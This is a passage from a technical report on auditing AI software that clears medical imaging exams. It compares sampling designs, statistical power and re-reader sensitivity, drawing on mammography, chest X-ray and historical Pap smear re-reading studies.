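Radiologists had missed all these cancers at screening, so the two studies are weaker evidence about cancers that a radiologist would see and an AI would miss. Such cancers do occur. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* lists two cancers that scored only 2 out of 10, one of them a small invasive tumour of grade 3, the most aggressive grade. The cancers that AI misses also tend to be small. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, their median size was 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for cancers that human readers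 missed.

When the AI is working normally, it therefore seems to rarely clear an exam confidently when a cancer is plainly visible. However, we can't predict from these data what scores it will give the additional cancers it misses after a new scanner is introduced or an update is faulty.

### Reserving some re-reads for low scores

A department can protect itself by re-reading a minimum number of exams from every stratum. How much this helps depends on how the department counts the misses. The table compares five audits of 6,000 re-reads each, with alarms set to keep the overall false alarm rate at most 5%.

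| How the 6,000 re-reads are chosen | Alarm | Power, even doubling | Power, whole rise in lowest stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 7 misses | 39% | 39% |
| All from the top tenth | 26 misses | 97% | 4% |
| Half from the top tenth, half at random | 17 misses | 84% | 10% |
| The same, with a separate alarm for the lowest stratum | 17 misses in the upper strata or 2 in the lowest | 83% | 51% |
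| Half from the top tenth, half from the lowest stratum | 16 misses in the top tenth or 2 in the lowest stratum | 74% | 77% |

In the third row, the random half includes exams with low scores, but the department adds all the misses together. A rise in misses in the lowest stratum increases the expected total only from 10.5 to 12, which is well within chance variation.

Adding a separate alarm for the lowest stratum raises the power from 10% to 51% with the same re-reads. The random half of the sample contains about 1,800 exams from that stratum, with an average of 0.15 misses before the rise and 1.65 after it. Two misses there would be so unusual at the baseline rate that they justify an alarm by themselves. If misses instead double evenly across the strata, adding this alarm barely reduces power.

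The last design has about the same power in both scenarios, but it samples no exams from the middle stratum, so it would not detect a rise confined to that stratum. The half-random design has some chance of detecting it.

An alarm at two misses also depends on the lowest stratum being as safe as the example assumes. In Bergan and colleagues' data, Norwegian exams with scores of 1 to 3 had 0.21 screen-detected cancers per 1,000, not the assumed 0.083. At that rate, 3,000 re-reads from the lowest stratum would set off a false alarm about 13% of the time. The example site can't easily check its own rate, because two years of its old exams would contain only one or two misses in that stratum. After a second miss, it would be sensible to re-read more low-scoring exams before switching off the AI.

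### Sampling by scanner or patient group

A department can also enrich its sample by something other than the AI score, and the Swiss data suggest that scanner manufacturer is a good choice. If the common threshold had been used to clear exams, Philips mammograms would have made up 30% of the cleared exams and 75% of the screen-detected cancers among them. Re-reading only Philips exams would have needed 60% fewer re-reads than a random sample to detect an even doubling. Including the five interval cancers that the AI did not flag, all imaged on Siemens machines, reduces the saving to 48%.

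If a department still wants to use AI scores, it should rank them separately for each scanner. Half of the Philips mammograms scored 3 or less, so a single ranking across scanners would put most of them in the lowest stratum, where an enriched sample takes the fewest exams.

The best time to sample by scanner is just after a scanner change. The 12 cancers missed in about 5,500 Philips exams amount to 2.2 per 1,000. If a new machine raised a hospital's miss rate from 0.5 per 1,000 to that level, randomly re-reading about 2,500 of the machine's cleared exams would detect the rise with 80% power, whatever scores the missed exams have. The example site clears about that many exams in two months.

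Targeting patient groups is less promising. In Bissoto and colleagues' study, a finding had a 61% chance of being missed in the recorded group with the lowest sensitivity, compared with 53% among all patients. If the finding were equally common in both, re-reading only that group would find just 15% more misses per exam. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, but that the data available to developers don't always identify those groups.

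### Sampling by a second algorithm

A second company's algorithm could score the cleared exams, and radiologists could re-read the ones it scores highest. The second algorithm's value depends on how many of the first AI's confident misses it scores high. Suppose the tenth of exams it scores highest contains 60% of the usual misses, as in the worked example, and new confident misses double the first AI's miss rate. If half of the new misses are in that tenth, re-reading 3,000 exams from it has 69% power to detect the rise. If only a tenth of the new misses are there, as expected by chance, the power is 12%.

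Mammography algorithms differ in which cancers they find. RSNA reports that in its 2023 mammography contest, which drew more than 1,500 teams, a combination of leading algorithms came close to the accuracy of human readers. The best single algorithm found 48.6% of the cancers, and the best three together found 60.7%. The other two therefore made up for about a quarter of the cancers that the best one missed.

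A department that uses several models can also sample the exams on which they disagree. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford University system that checks a commercial AI that detects brain bleeds. Five neural networks of different designs read the same CT scan, and the system counts how many agree with the AI. By the published counts, the AI missed bleeds in 532 of 2,919 scans. At least one network disagreed with the AI in 415 of these cases, but all five made the same mistake in the other 117. Many of the shared errors involved extremely subtle bleeds.

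The Stanford team's system, designed to alert doctors to doubtful results, worked poorly for negative results when bleeds were uncommon. If 5% of patients had a bleed, reviewing the negatives that all five networks disputed improved accuracy by 0.41%, but 1.4% of cases were false alarms. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, conclude that false alarms at low prevalence often outweigh the gains.

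For an audit, the same figures are encouraging. A false alarm adds only one re-read, and roughly one alert in five would be a real miss, compared with one in 50 of all negative results. But the system needs labelled scans for training, and Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that about 4,600 gave nearly the best performance. The system also performed differently across gender, age and racial groups, so it could also have hidden strata.

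A second algorithm helps least when the image itself makes the finding hard to detect. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested lung CT software from two companies on 100 patients, each with a nodule. One product missed 13 nodules and the other missed 14, despite their different designs. Most of the missed nodules were ground-glass opacities, faint hazy patches that can be early cancers. Their average density was almost the same for both products, at −737 and −727 on the CT scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. At that density, a patch barely stands out from healthy lung.

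Algorithms from the same company are also likely to fail together. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* that three chest X-ray models from one Japanese developer all lost the most sensitivity on the faintest lesions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors overlap more when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and also when both are accurate. A hospital that buys the two best products may therefore find that they miss many of the same lesions.

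A new scanner that was absent from both algorithms' training data could lower both sets of scores. Before relying on a second algorithm, a department can run it on known misses, including any from the period when radiologists still read every exam, and see how many score high. At the example site, only one or two of these known misses would be confident misses.

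## What happened when negatives were re-read at random and by score?

American laboratories that read cervical smears have tried both random and score-based re-reading. US rules require them to re-read at least a tenth of the smears they call negative, and from 1995 they could let a machine choose those smears by score. In one large trial, routine re-reading found 11 abnormal smears that the first reader had missed, and re-reading by score found 80. Selecting by score was clearly better at finding errors, but a laboratory can't work out its overall error rate from those 80 smears. The re-reading also left out the smears that the machine cleared on its own.

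### The 10% rule

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a glass slide with 50,000 to 300,000 cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist may examine nearly 100 slides in a day, searching each under a microscope for what may be only a dozen abnormal cells, according to FDA Consumer (1996), the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Press reports in the 1980s about poor laboratories helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Under the regulations, a laboratory must re-read at least 10% of the cases that its staff interpreted as negative before it reports those results. It draws the cases at random from its whole caseload, but must include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.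 The staff who first read the slides should not know which ones will be re-read.

Laboratories decide for themselves who is at high risk. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, 2025) reports that 78.5% of 492 surveyed laboratories counted women with an untreated abnormal smear in the previous year as high risk, and 67.3% counted those with an abnormal biopsy.

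Adding high-risk women to the re-read sample helps a laboratory find errors but distorts its estimate of the error rate. According to CDC, a focused review can identify problem staff or practices, but only random re-reading can give a laboratory's false negative rate.

The false negative rate is the share of abnormal smears that the first reader called negative, or one minus sensitivity. In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 positives among 1,000 smears, and re-reading the other 980 turns up 5 more. The false negative rate is 5/25, or 20%, and CDC suggests investigating any higher rate. The equivalent of the miss rate is 5 in 980, or 5.1 per 1,000 negatives. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* warns that some papers report this second figure as the false negative rate.

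In the appendix, a random sample spanning 15 years at one independent laboratory had 3 to 7 false negatives per 1,000 negative smears, counting atypical cells of uncertain significance. That is 6 to 14 times the rate of 0.5 per 1,000 in the worked example for cleared exams.

In 1993, a Rhode Island hospital re-read almost 30,000 slides after federal inspectors found serious deficiencies in its laboratory. The laboratory had been right in 99.4% of cases, and the CDC says complete re-reading is rarely productive. A random sample of 3,000 slides would have contained about 18 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at between 3.6 and 9.5 per 1,000. But only the full re-reading could find all of the roughly 180 wrong results.

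### Letting a machine choose the slides

The FDA approved NeoPath's AutoPap 300 QC on 29 September 1995 (FDA, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, 1995). In Vivo (1996) reported that laboratories could use it to replace the random part of their re-reading. In March 1996, the Health Care Financing Administration, which enforced the smear rules, confirmed that laboratories could use it to select slides for review.

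A cytotechnologist still read every slide first. AutoPap then scanned the negatives, measured features such as cell size, shape and texture, and selected the 10% to 20% of slides most likely to contain abnormal cells. A cytotechnologist read those again. FDA Consumer describes a study of more than 4,000 negatives in which re-reading a random 10% found about one in ten of the false negatives, while re-reading the 10% selected by AutoPap found up to half.

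The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee's *Summary Report* (1996) describes a larger evaluation that Tom Anderson presented to the federal committee in March 1996. People had re-read all the negatives among its 12,000 slides for comparison. AutoPap detected 34% of all the false negatives and more than half of those with definite lesions or cancer. The 34% figure indicates weaker clustering than the 60% assumed in the worked example, and is closer to the 41% in Norwegian mammograms when the AI clears scores up to 9.

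Committee members questioned what counted as a false negative. Biopsies had confirmed some, but most had no such evidence. One member pointed out that atypical cells of uncertain significance made up much of the total. Experts often disagree about such cells, so part of the 34% may reflect differences of opinion.

Anderson also asked the committee to consider changing the rule to let laboratories re-read negatives chosen either by an approved machine or at random. The chairman replied that changing the regulations would be long and laborious. The rule still required random selection, but the enforcing agency considered a laboratory compliant if it followed the device maker's instructions.

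### Eleven errors against eighty

NeoPath's next trial, reported in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998), put the same slides through two procedures. In the routine procedure, cytotechnologists read every slide and then re-read a random 10% of the negatives. In the other, AutoPap ranked the slides, and the laboratory archived the lowest-ranked quarter as normal, unread. Cytotechnologists read the rest, knowing each slide's ranking, and about 15% with the highest rankings got a second reading. Further review settled any disagreement between the two procedures.

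Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from the trial. Routine re-reading found 11 abnormal slides and lowered the laboratories' false negative rate by less than 1%. Re-reading the slides AutoPap selected found 80 and lowered the rate by 5.7%. They also describe the second reduction as more than 25%, which is consistent if the 5.7 is in percentage points, from a starting rate of a little over 20%. The trial would then have included about 1,400 abnormal slides.

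Only part of this sevenfold difference came from the choice of slides. The re-readers missed 73% of the abnormal slides in the routine sample but only 34% in AutoPap's selection. These rates imply that the routine sample contained about 41 abnormal slides and AutoPap's about 121. AutoPap's selection therefore had about three times as many abnormal slides, in a sample up to 1.6 times as large, and the re-readers recognised more than twice the share of them. Abnormal cells may have been easier to see on high-ranked slides, or knowing the ranking may have made the re-readers more careful.

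PAPNET, another machine of the period, had less consistent results. It picked out the 128 most suspicious cells or clusters on each negative slide for a cytotechnologist to review. Its maker told the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee that this had revealed abnormalities in over 4.8% of smears that laboratories had called normal. But *Studies show mixed results for Papnet* describes a study by O'Leary in which re-reading with PAPNET identified no additional lesions, only a few atypical results.

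### Choosing slides by patient

A laboratory can also enrich its sample without a machine. In *Percentages of cervical cytologic diagnoses as a quality assurance method* (1998), researchers sorted smears by the 11 clinics and other sources that had sent them. They re-read every negative from sources where more than 20% of smears were positive, and 5% of the negatives from the others. This gave a false negative fraction of 5.9%, compared with 3% from re-reading a random 10% of all negatives.

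The researchers' stated aim was the yield. If the 5% was a random draw, the laboratory could also have estimated the overall rate by giving each slide from a low-risk source a sampling weight of 20 and every other slide a weight of 1.

A state laboratory in CDC's appendix had a similar gain from targeted re-reading. It found about 7 false negatives per 1,000 negative smears in a random sample, 15 per 1,000 among high-risk patients, and 136 per 1,000 among earlier negative smears from women in whom it later found a lesion.

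US laboratories must also do this kind of look-back. When a woman has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must review any available negative smears from her previous five years. A hospital could do the same by re-reading the cleared chest X-rays of every patient who later develops lung cancer. This would probably find more misses per re-read than any sampling by AI score, but it would find them late, and only in patients whose diagnosis reached the hospital.

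Targeting re-reads by risk can also stop being worthwhile when other tests change. Many laboratories re-read negative smears from women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. Narkcham and Thrall (2021) examined 3,618 such re-reads with follow-up biopsies in *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*. They judged the practice low-yield now that laboratories can test for individual HPV types.

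### The quarter of slides that nobody read

The closest precedent for an AI-cleared exam is a Pap smear slide that NeoPath's AutoPap archived without a human reading. An FDA advisory panel rejected this use in September 1996, and NeoPath returned with data on about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The panel then voted 8–0 in favour, with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

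The approval followed on 5 May 1998. Under the terms in FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), AutoPap could archive up to 25% of slides as needing no further review and had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. In the trial, the slides for second review came from the top of the ranking, so they were the ones least like the archived slides. The FDA's statement of intended use does not include re-reading any archived slides.

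The 10% rule did not clearly fill this gap. Read literally, it applies only to cases that qualified staff interpret as negative, so it doesn't cover a slide that no person has interpreted. Federal inspectors are instructed to ask how a laboratory ensures it archives the correct slides, but the instructions don't set a number of slides to re-read.

The main safeguard in the terms of approval was that laboratories could not use AutoPap on slides they had designated as high-risk. This restriction lowers the number of misses among archived slides, but it can't reveal a later decline in AutoPap's performance.

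The trial could check the archived slides because cytotechnologists had also read them in the routine procedure. Overall, the AutoPap procedure was more sensitive than routine practice. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that the procedure reduced false negatives and false positives across five laboratories.

In a later British trial, automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading for moderate or severe precancerous changes and cancer. But archiving slides marked "no further review" would have missed less than 1% of such disease if limited to routine screening samples. This percentage is a share of all such disease, so it doesn't give the number of misses per 1,000 archived slides.

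Independent reviewers were cautious about the wider literature. Broadstock's *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices* concluded that the sensitivity and specificity of the new devices could not be determined reliably. NCCHTA's *Cervical Screening Programs* (2005), a British review, found little rigorous primary research and included no studies of the version of AutoPap on sale in 2002.

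### Second readings of chest X-rays

One large test of AI-selected re-reading checked radiologists rather than an AI. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) studied 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Radiologists had already reported all of them. Software from Oxipit analysed each image, extracted the findings from the written report, and flagged the exam if the image seemed to show something the report did not mention.

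The software flagged 5,289 exams, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed them and judged that 47 had a clinically relevant missed finding. The hospitals' own radiologists then confirmed 35. They rejected seven because the finding was not clearly there, three because it was already known and had not changed, and two because it wasn't clinically relevant. The confirmed findings were 25 nodules or masses, six cases of pneumothorax and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

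That is 151 reviews for each confirmed miss. The reviews averaged about three seconds because the software marked the suspicious area and the radiologist could dismiss most flags immediately. The first review therefore took less than eight minutes per confirmed miss. But a radiologist working that fast may have wrongly dismissed some flags, and the hospitals' radiologists checked only the 47 selected cases.

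The table compares the yield of these searches. Re-read counts for the smear trial are estimated from the sampling percentages, and the smear figures include atypical cells as errors.

| Search | Re-reads | Errors found | Re-reads per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renshaw and colleagues, routine 10% | about 2,400 | 11 | about 220 |
| Renshaw and colleagues, AutoPap's selection | at most 3,800 | 80 | at most 47 |
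| CDC, state laboratory, random sample | 1,000 | about 7 | about 140 |
| CDC, same laboratory, high-risk patients | 1,000 | about 15 | about 67 |
| Topff and colleagues, general hospital | 3,942 | 21 | 188 |
| Topff and colleagues, cancer centre | 1,347 | 14 | 96 |

A low number of re-reads per error doesn't prove that the selection worked well, because the number also depends on how common errors are and what counts as one. Topff and colleagues cite Hwang and colleagues' study of 4,208 X-rays reported as normal, in which AI flagged 103 relevant misses and raised 591 false alarms, or about seven reviews per miss.

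Nobody re-read the 19,815 exams that Oxipit's software did not flag, so the study can't show how much the flagging helped. If those exams contained no misses, a random search of all the exams would have taken 717 reviews per miss, almost five times as many as the flagged exams took. If they contained another 35 misses, a random search would have taken 359 reviews per miss. If they contained about 131, the software would have selected exams no better than chance.

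A random sample of the unflagged exams would have narrowed this range. Re-reading about 1,700 of them without finding a miss would have shown, by the rule of three, that the whole group probably contained no more than 35 misses. The software could flag only certain findings, such as nodules, rib fractures and badly placed devices, so it would not have flagged other kinds of miss, however obvious.

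This method doesn't transfer directly to cleared exams, because they have no independent radiologist's report for the software to check.

### Finding errors or noticing a change

A laboratory that switched from random re-reading to AutoPap might record seven times as many errors, as in the trial, even though its first readers were as accurate as before. It could use the count to track change only after setting a new baseline with the same machine and selection rule. Comparing laboratories would be harder still, since one that used AutoPap would seem much worse than one that sampled at random.

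Random selection doesn't guarantee a correct rate either. Renshaw and colleagues conclude that laboratories cannot use routine re-reading to calculate their false negative rate, because re-readers overlook so many abnormal slides. Suppose the re-readers in CDC's example, who found 5 more positives, had also overlooked 73% of the abnormal slides. There would then have been 18 or 19 positives to find, and the false negative rate would have been 48% instead of 20%. Measuring the rate requires a random sample, as CDC says, but the laboratory also has to know how many errors its re-readers overlook.

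A change in the number of errors is easier to detect, provided re-readers miss a steady share of them. Renshaw and colleagues call routine re-reading extremely ineffective at finding errors, but its 11 errors would be enough to support an alarm. If a laboratory expects 11 errors and sets the alarm at 18, it has a 3% chance of a false alarm and an 83% chance of detecting a doubling. If it expects 80 errors from AutoPap's selection and sets the alarm at 96, it could detect a rise as small as 30% with about the same probability. The AutoPap calculation assumes that errors rise evenly across all slides, including the low-ranked ones that nobody reads twice.

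About 2,400 re-reads were enough for this in the trial's routine sample because errors were so common. The same number of cleared exams would contain 1.2 misses on average at a rate of 0.5 per 1,000, and about 7 at 3 per 1,000, a plausible rate for chest X-rays. The smear results are therefore a better guide for chest X-rays than for mammograms.

AutoPap is a weaker guide to how much sampling by AI score would help. It ranked slides that a person had already read, so a slide with abnormal cells that a tired cytotechnologist had overlooked could still rank high. An imaging AI's scores are not independent of its own mistakes, so having a second company's algorithm choose the re-reads would be closer to what AutoPap did.

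Under the smear rule, laboratories re-read the sampled smears before reporting them, so an error they find never reaches the patient as a normal result. Hospitals could do the same with either kind of sample by holding back the reports of the cleared exams chosen for audit until a radiologist has read them. An enriched sample would then protect more patients per re-read than a random one, as long as misses are more common among the oversampled exams.

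## Will the radiologist who re-reads find the misses?

A single radiologist re-reading cleared exams may find only about half of the misses. In that case, detecting a doubling of the miss rate from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 takes about 33,000 random re-reads, compared with 18,100 if the radiologist found every miss. The radiologist will also flag hundreds of exams that show nothing important, so someone has to check each flag before it counts as a miss.

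### How overlooked misses enlarge the sample

If a re-reader finds a share *s* of the misses in a sample, *n* re-reads at a miss rate of *p* yield *nps* found misses on average instead of *np*. The audit must still find about nine misses at the baseline rate, so it needs 1/*s* times as many re-reads.

The AITIC trial gives a rough value for *s*. According to ScreenPoint Medical, 10 of the 11 cancers that the AI strategy missed had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers. If each reader noticed 5 of those 10 and both noticed the eleventh, a single reader would have found 6 of the 11, or 55%.

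The table shows the effect of different values of *s*. The last two columns are for a department that re-reads 18,100 exams because it assumed a perfect re-reader.

| Share of misses found | Re-reads for 80% power | Power of 18,100 re-reads, alarm at 15 | The same, alarm lowered to suit *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18,100 | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 20,100 | 66% | 75% |
| 70% | 25,900 | 29% | 61% |
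| 55% | 32,900 | 8% | 54% |
| 40% | 45,300 | 1% | 44% |

A department that doesn't know *s* can't lower the alarm safely, so it may have an audit that almost never goes off.

These figures assume that the baseline of 0.5 per 1,000 counts every miss, including those a re-reader would overlook. If the hospital measured its baseline by the same kind of single re-reading, the baseline already excludes the overlooked misses, and 18,100 re-reads are still enough. The figures also assume that *s* stays the same when the miss rate rises. If a faulty update made the AI clear exams with large, obvious tumours, re-readers would find a larger share of the new misses than of the old ones.

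The 55% is probably too high because it leaves out cancers that both readers missed. If the readers worked independently and every cancer was equally hard to see, having only one cancer found by both would imply about 36 cancers in all, of which each reader found a sixth. That estimate rests on a single cancer, but the sample size hardly depends on it. Whatever the true total, one reader found about 6 cancers in 19,900 cleared exams, and at that rate it takes about 30,000 re-reads to find nine.

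Readers agree much more often about ordinary cancers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 401,682 English screening exams that two people had read independently. At repeat screens, at least one reader flagged 3,113 of the women who had cancer or developed it by the next screen, and both readers flagged 2,564 of these 3,113. One reader alone would have found 91% of them. The cancers that an AI clears seem to be ones that people also find hard.

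### Why flags need adjudication

Each of the English readers flagged about 3% of the cancer-free women at repeat screens, and 8% to 9% at first screens, where there were no earlier images to compare. At 3%, 18,100 re-reads would produce about 540 flags, but only about nine of the exams would be true misses. If the number of misses doubled, the nine extra would be hard to detect in the flag count, which varies by about 23 in either direction by chance. The department therefore has to count confirmed misses rather than flags.

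An adjudicator with more information than the re-reader had should check the exact spot the re-reader marked, rather than a second reader being asked to agree. Quinn and colleagues' second readers also flagged about half of the cancer-free women whom the first had flagged at repeat screens, so requiring agreement would halve the false flags. However, it would also have thrown out 10 of the 11 AITIC cancers.

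In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023) had two senior radiologists independently judge 330 findings that software had flagged as missing from an English hospital's chest reports. A third radiologist settled disagreements. The radiologists upheld 63 findings, but the share ranged from none of the 33 suspected cases of pneumothorax to 46% of the suspected emphysema. For widened aortas it was 43%. Because there is no international standard for measuring most of the aorta, as the researchers point out, adjudicators need a written definition as much as re-readers do.

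A panel can be stricter or more lenient than a single adjudicator, depending on its instructions. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues had a panel of two or three senior readers take a second look at AI-flagged mammograms and told them to recall women even for subtle changes that might suggest cancer.

Earlier images can show that a finding is old. The first reviewer in Topff and colleagues' study had no access to earlier images, which showed that the three findings the hospitals rejected were old.

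Later images can prove that a disease was there. RSNA published the X-ray of a 44-year-old man with chest pain that both an AI and the radiologist's report had called normal. A CT scan five hours later showed pneumonia. However, people see more on the earlier image when they know the outcome. *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2016) reports an experiment suggesting that this is true of radiologists. Estimates of the share of cancers that readers had missed on earlier mammograms range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew about the later cancer. Adjudicators should therefore record what they see on the cleared exam before they open the later scan.

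When no other images exist, the hospital may have to call the patient back for tests. The tests give the clearest answer, but most of the people worried by a callback will be healthy.

Adjudicators make mistakes too, and even a low error rate matters when there are so many false flags. If they wrongly uphold one false flag in 100, they add about five false misses to the nine real ones. An alarm set at 15 misses would then go off falsely 48% of the time. Raising the threshold to 22 brings the false alarm rate back under 5% but reduces the power to 65%.

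The number of misses found also depends on how thoroughly the readers look. Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*, had two thoracic radiologists re-read 2,407 X-rays that American and Indian reports had called normal. They judged that 342 (14%) showed a finding missing from the report. The abstract reports 312 clinically important findings, but the main text reports 273. Bhatia and colleagues confirmed missed findings in less than 1% of scans for each condition they studied, but they checked only what the software had flagged. Kaviani's readers examined every image, but they settled disagreements between themselves and had no CT scans to check their judgement, so some of the 342 may be false positives.

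### What the hospital owes the patients

An audit of 18,100 exams finds about nine patients whose disease was missed, even when the AI works as well as it did at the start. The hospital has to tell these patients and arrange their care, so it must be able to trace each exam to a person. Bhatia and colleagues removed names from their images, but one scientist kept the key linking images to patients on a secure hospital computer. If both lead radiologists confirmed a significant missed finding, the hospital could identify the patient and notify the clinical team under its usual procedure. In Aberdeen, a clinician met each recalled woman and explained that the AI had detected something.

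An alarm also matters for patients whose exams nobody re-read. If a group of hospitals re-reads 18,100 of its 100,000 cleared exams and finds that the miss rate has doubled to 1 per 1,000, about 80 more patients with a missed finding are among the other 81,900. Switching off the AI doesn't help these patients, so the hospitals should at least also re-read the exams most likely to contain the remaining misses, such as those from the scanner or software version that caused the problem.

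### Do readers overlook more when findings are rare?

People searching images tend to miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an early laboratory experiment, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

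In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening list of a 14-radiologist practice over nine months, under invented names. One radiologist read each exam, and the practice missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 exams in a single session, so half of the exams they saw had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

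The later session was also a laboratory test in which the radiologists knew no patient depended on them, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. If rarity does explain all of it, a re-reader who finds 70% of the misses instead of 88% needs about 25,900 re-reads instead of 20,600. Even in the low-prevalence part of the experiment, about 1% of the exams had cancer, 20 times the share of misses in the worked example.

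By contrast, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) found that expecting more abnormalities didn't measurably change radiologists' accuracy. They showed 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Before each viewing, they usually told the radiologists a different number of abnormal images, from 9 to 22, but the actual number was always 15. The radiologists looked longer when they expected more abnormalities. However, even those given the lowest number were told to expect disease in almost a third of the images, so the result is weak evidence about a list on which nearly every exam is normal.

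Rarity seems to affect how much evidence people need before reporting a target more than how well they see it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that the published average is too high.

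The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices adjusted to the prevalence only when they received this feedback. Re-readers rarely learn the answer right away, so the shift may be weaker in an audit than in many laboratory studies.

If re-readers are too cautious, a department could ask them to flag more exams. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows what the trade-off might be. Radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% at the original screening, but they also recalled 33% of the healthy women instead of 2%. If re-readers performed like the original readers, an audit would require about 29,600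 re-reads and produce 470 false flags to adjudicate. If they performed like the study readers, it would require only 22,300 re-reads but produce 7,300 false flags. The study readers had no earlier images, which probably explains some of their false flags, so a milder instruction might still be worthwhile.

### Hiding which exams the AI has cleared

A department can make misses seem less rare by mixing cleared exams, unmarked, into a radiologist's ordinary list. In the first example of 10,000 exams, radiologists receive about 800 exams a month, of which 59 show a finding. If the department adds 200 cleared exams, about 6% of the combined list has a finding. If those 200 exams were on a separate list each month, the re-reader would see one miss in ten months and would soon learn to expect no findings.

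Mixing works only if the cleared exams look like the others. If the software normally marks suspicious areas, the radiologist can tell from an exam without marks that the AI found nothing. The department would have to hide the AI's output for every exam on the list, at least until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study supports hiding the AI's result from re-readers. When the same radiologists read the mammograms again six weeks later with the AI's result on the screen, they found 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. They found 16 cancers that they had missed the first time but missed 39 that they had found. Since the AI has called every cleared exam normal, a re-reader who can see its result is always under pressure to call the exam normal too.

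*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Second readers saw the marks of a first reader, which was either an AI or a radiologist. They corrected errors at a rate of 13.6% when they weren't told which it was, and 19.1% when they were. But of the 213 corrections in the published counts, 193 removed a false alarm and only 20 found a cancer the first reader had missed. The second readers overlooked the other 32 missed cancers. The study is therefore better evidence that people distrust an AI's false alarms than that they question its normal results.

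### Measuring the share found with known positives

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit. The department would insert exams with a known finding under invented names and use the share that re-readers flag to estimate *s*. The computer system would have to keep these exams out of real patient records. In the experiment, the system told radiologists that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and nobody reported recognising one beforehand.

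Fifty known positives give only a rough estimate. If re-readers find 35 of them, the true share they detect could be anywhere from 56% to 81%, and the number of re-reads needed could range from about 22,400 to 32,200. Narrowing the margin to plus or minus five percentage points takes more than 300 known positives.

Inserting the wrong exams does more harm. If a department inserts ordinary screening cancers, its re-readers may find 91% of them, as in England, and it will plan for 19,900 re-reads. But if they find only 55% of the cancers that the AI clears, that many re-reads will give it 13% power to detect a doubling, instead of 80%. The inserted exams should be ones that the AI would clear, but the example site has only about 14 of those from two years. Several hospitals that use the same software could pool theirs.

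Inserting known positives also changes the reading. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added trials that contained a target. In one experiment, the share of targets found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared often in the added trials. For the letter that appeared in few of them, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. If radiologists respond the same way, inserted lung nodules will make them better at finding nodules but not necessarily collapsed lungs.

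Airports use a similar system, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage to train and monitor screeners. Better detection also helps an audit, as long as the department keeps inserting the same kinds of findings at the same rate. If 50 known positives among 18,100 re-reads make re-readers more alert, they may find fewer of the AI's misses after the department stops inserting positives, and the department may wrongly conclude that the AI has improved.

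### Should two radiologists re-read each exam?

Two independent re-readers find more misses per exam than one, but usually fewer per reading, because the second reader can add only what the first overlooked, while a reading of a new exam can find any miss. In AITIC, one reader found about 6 of the 11 cancers and the second added 5. At those rates, an audit needs 18,100 exams read twice (36,200 readings), compared with about 33,000 exams read once.

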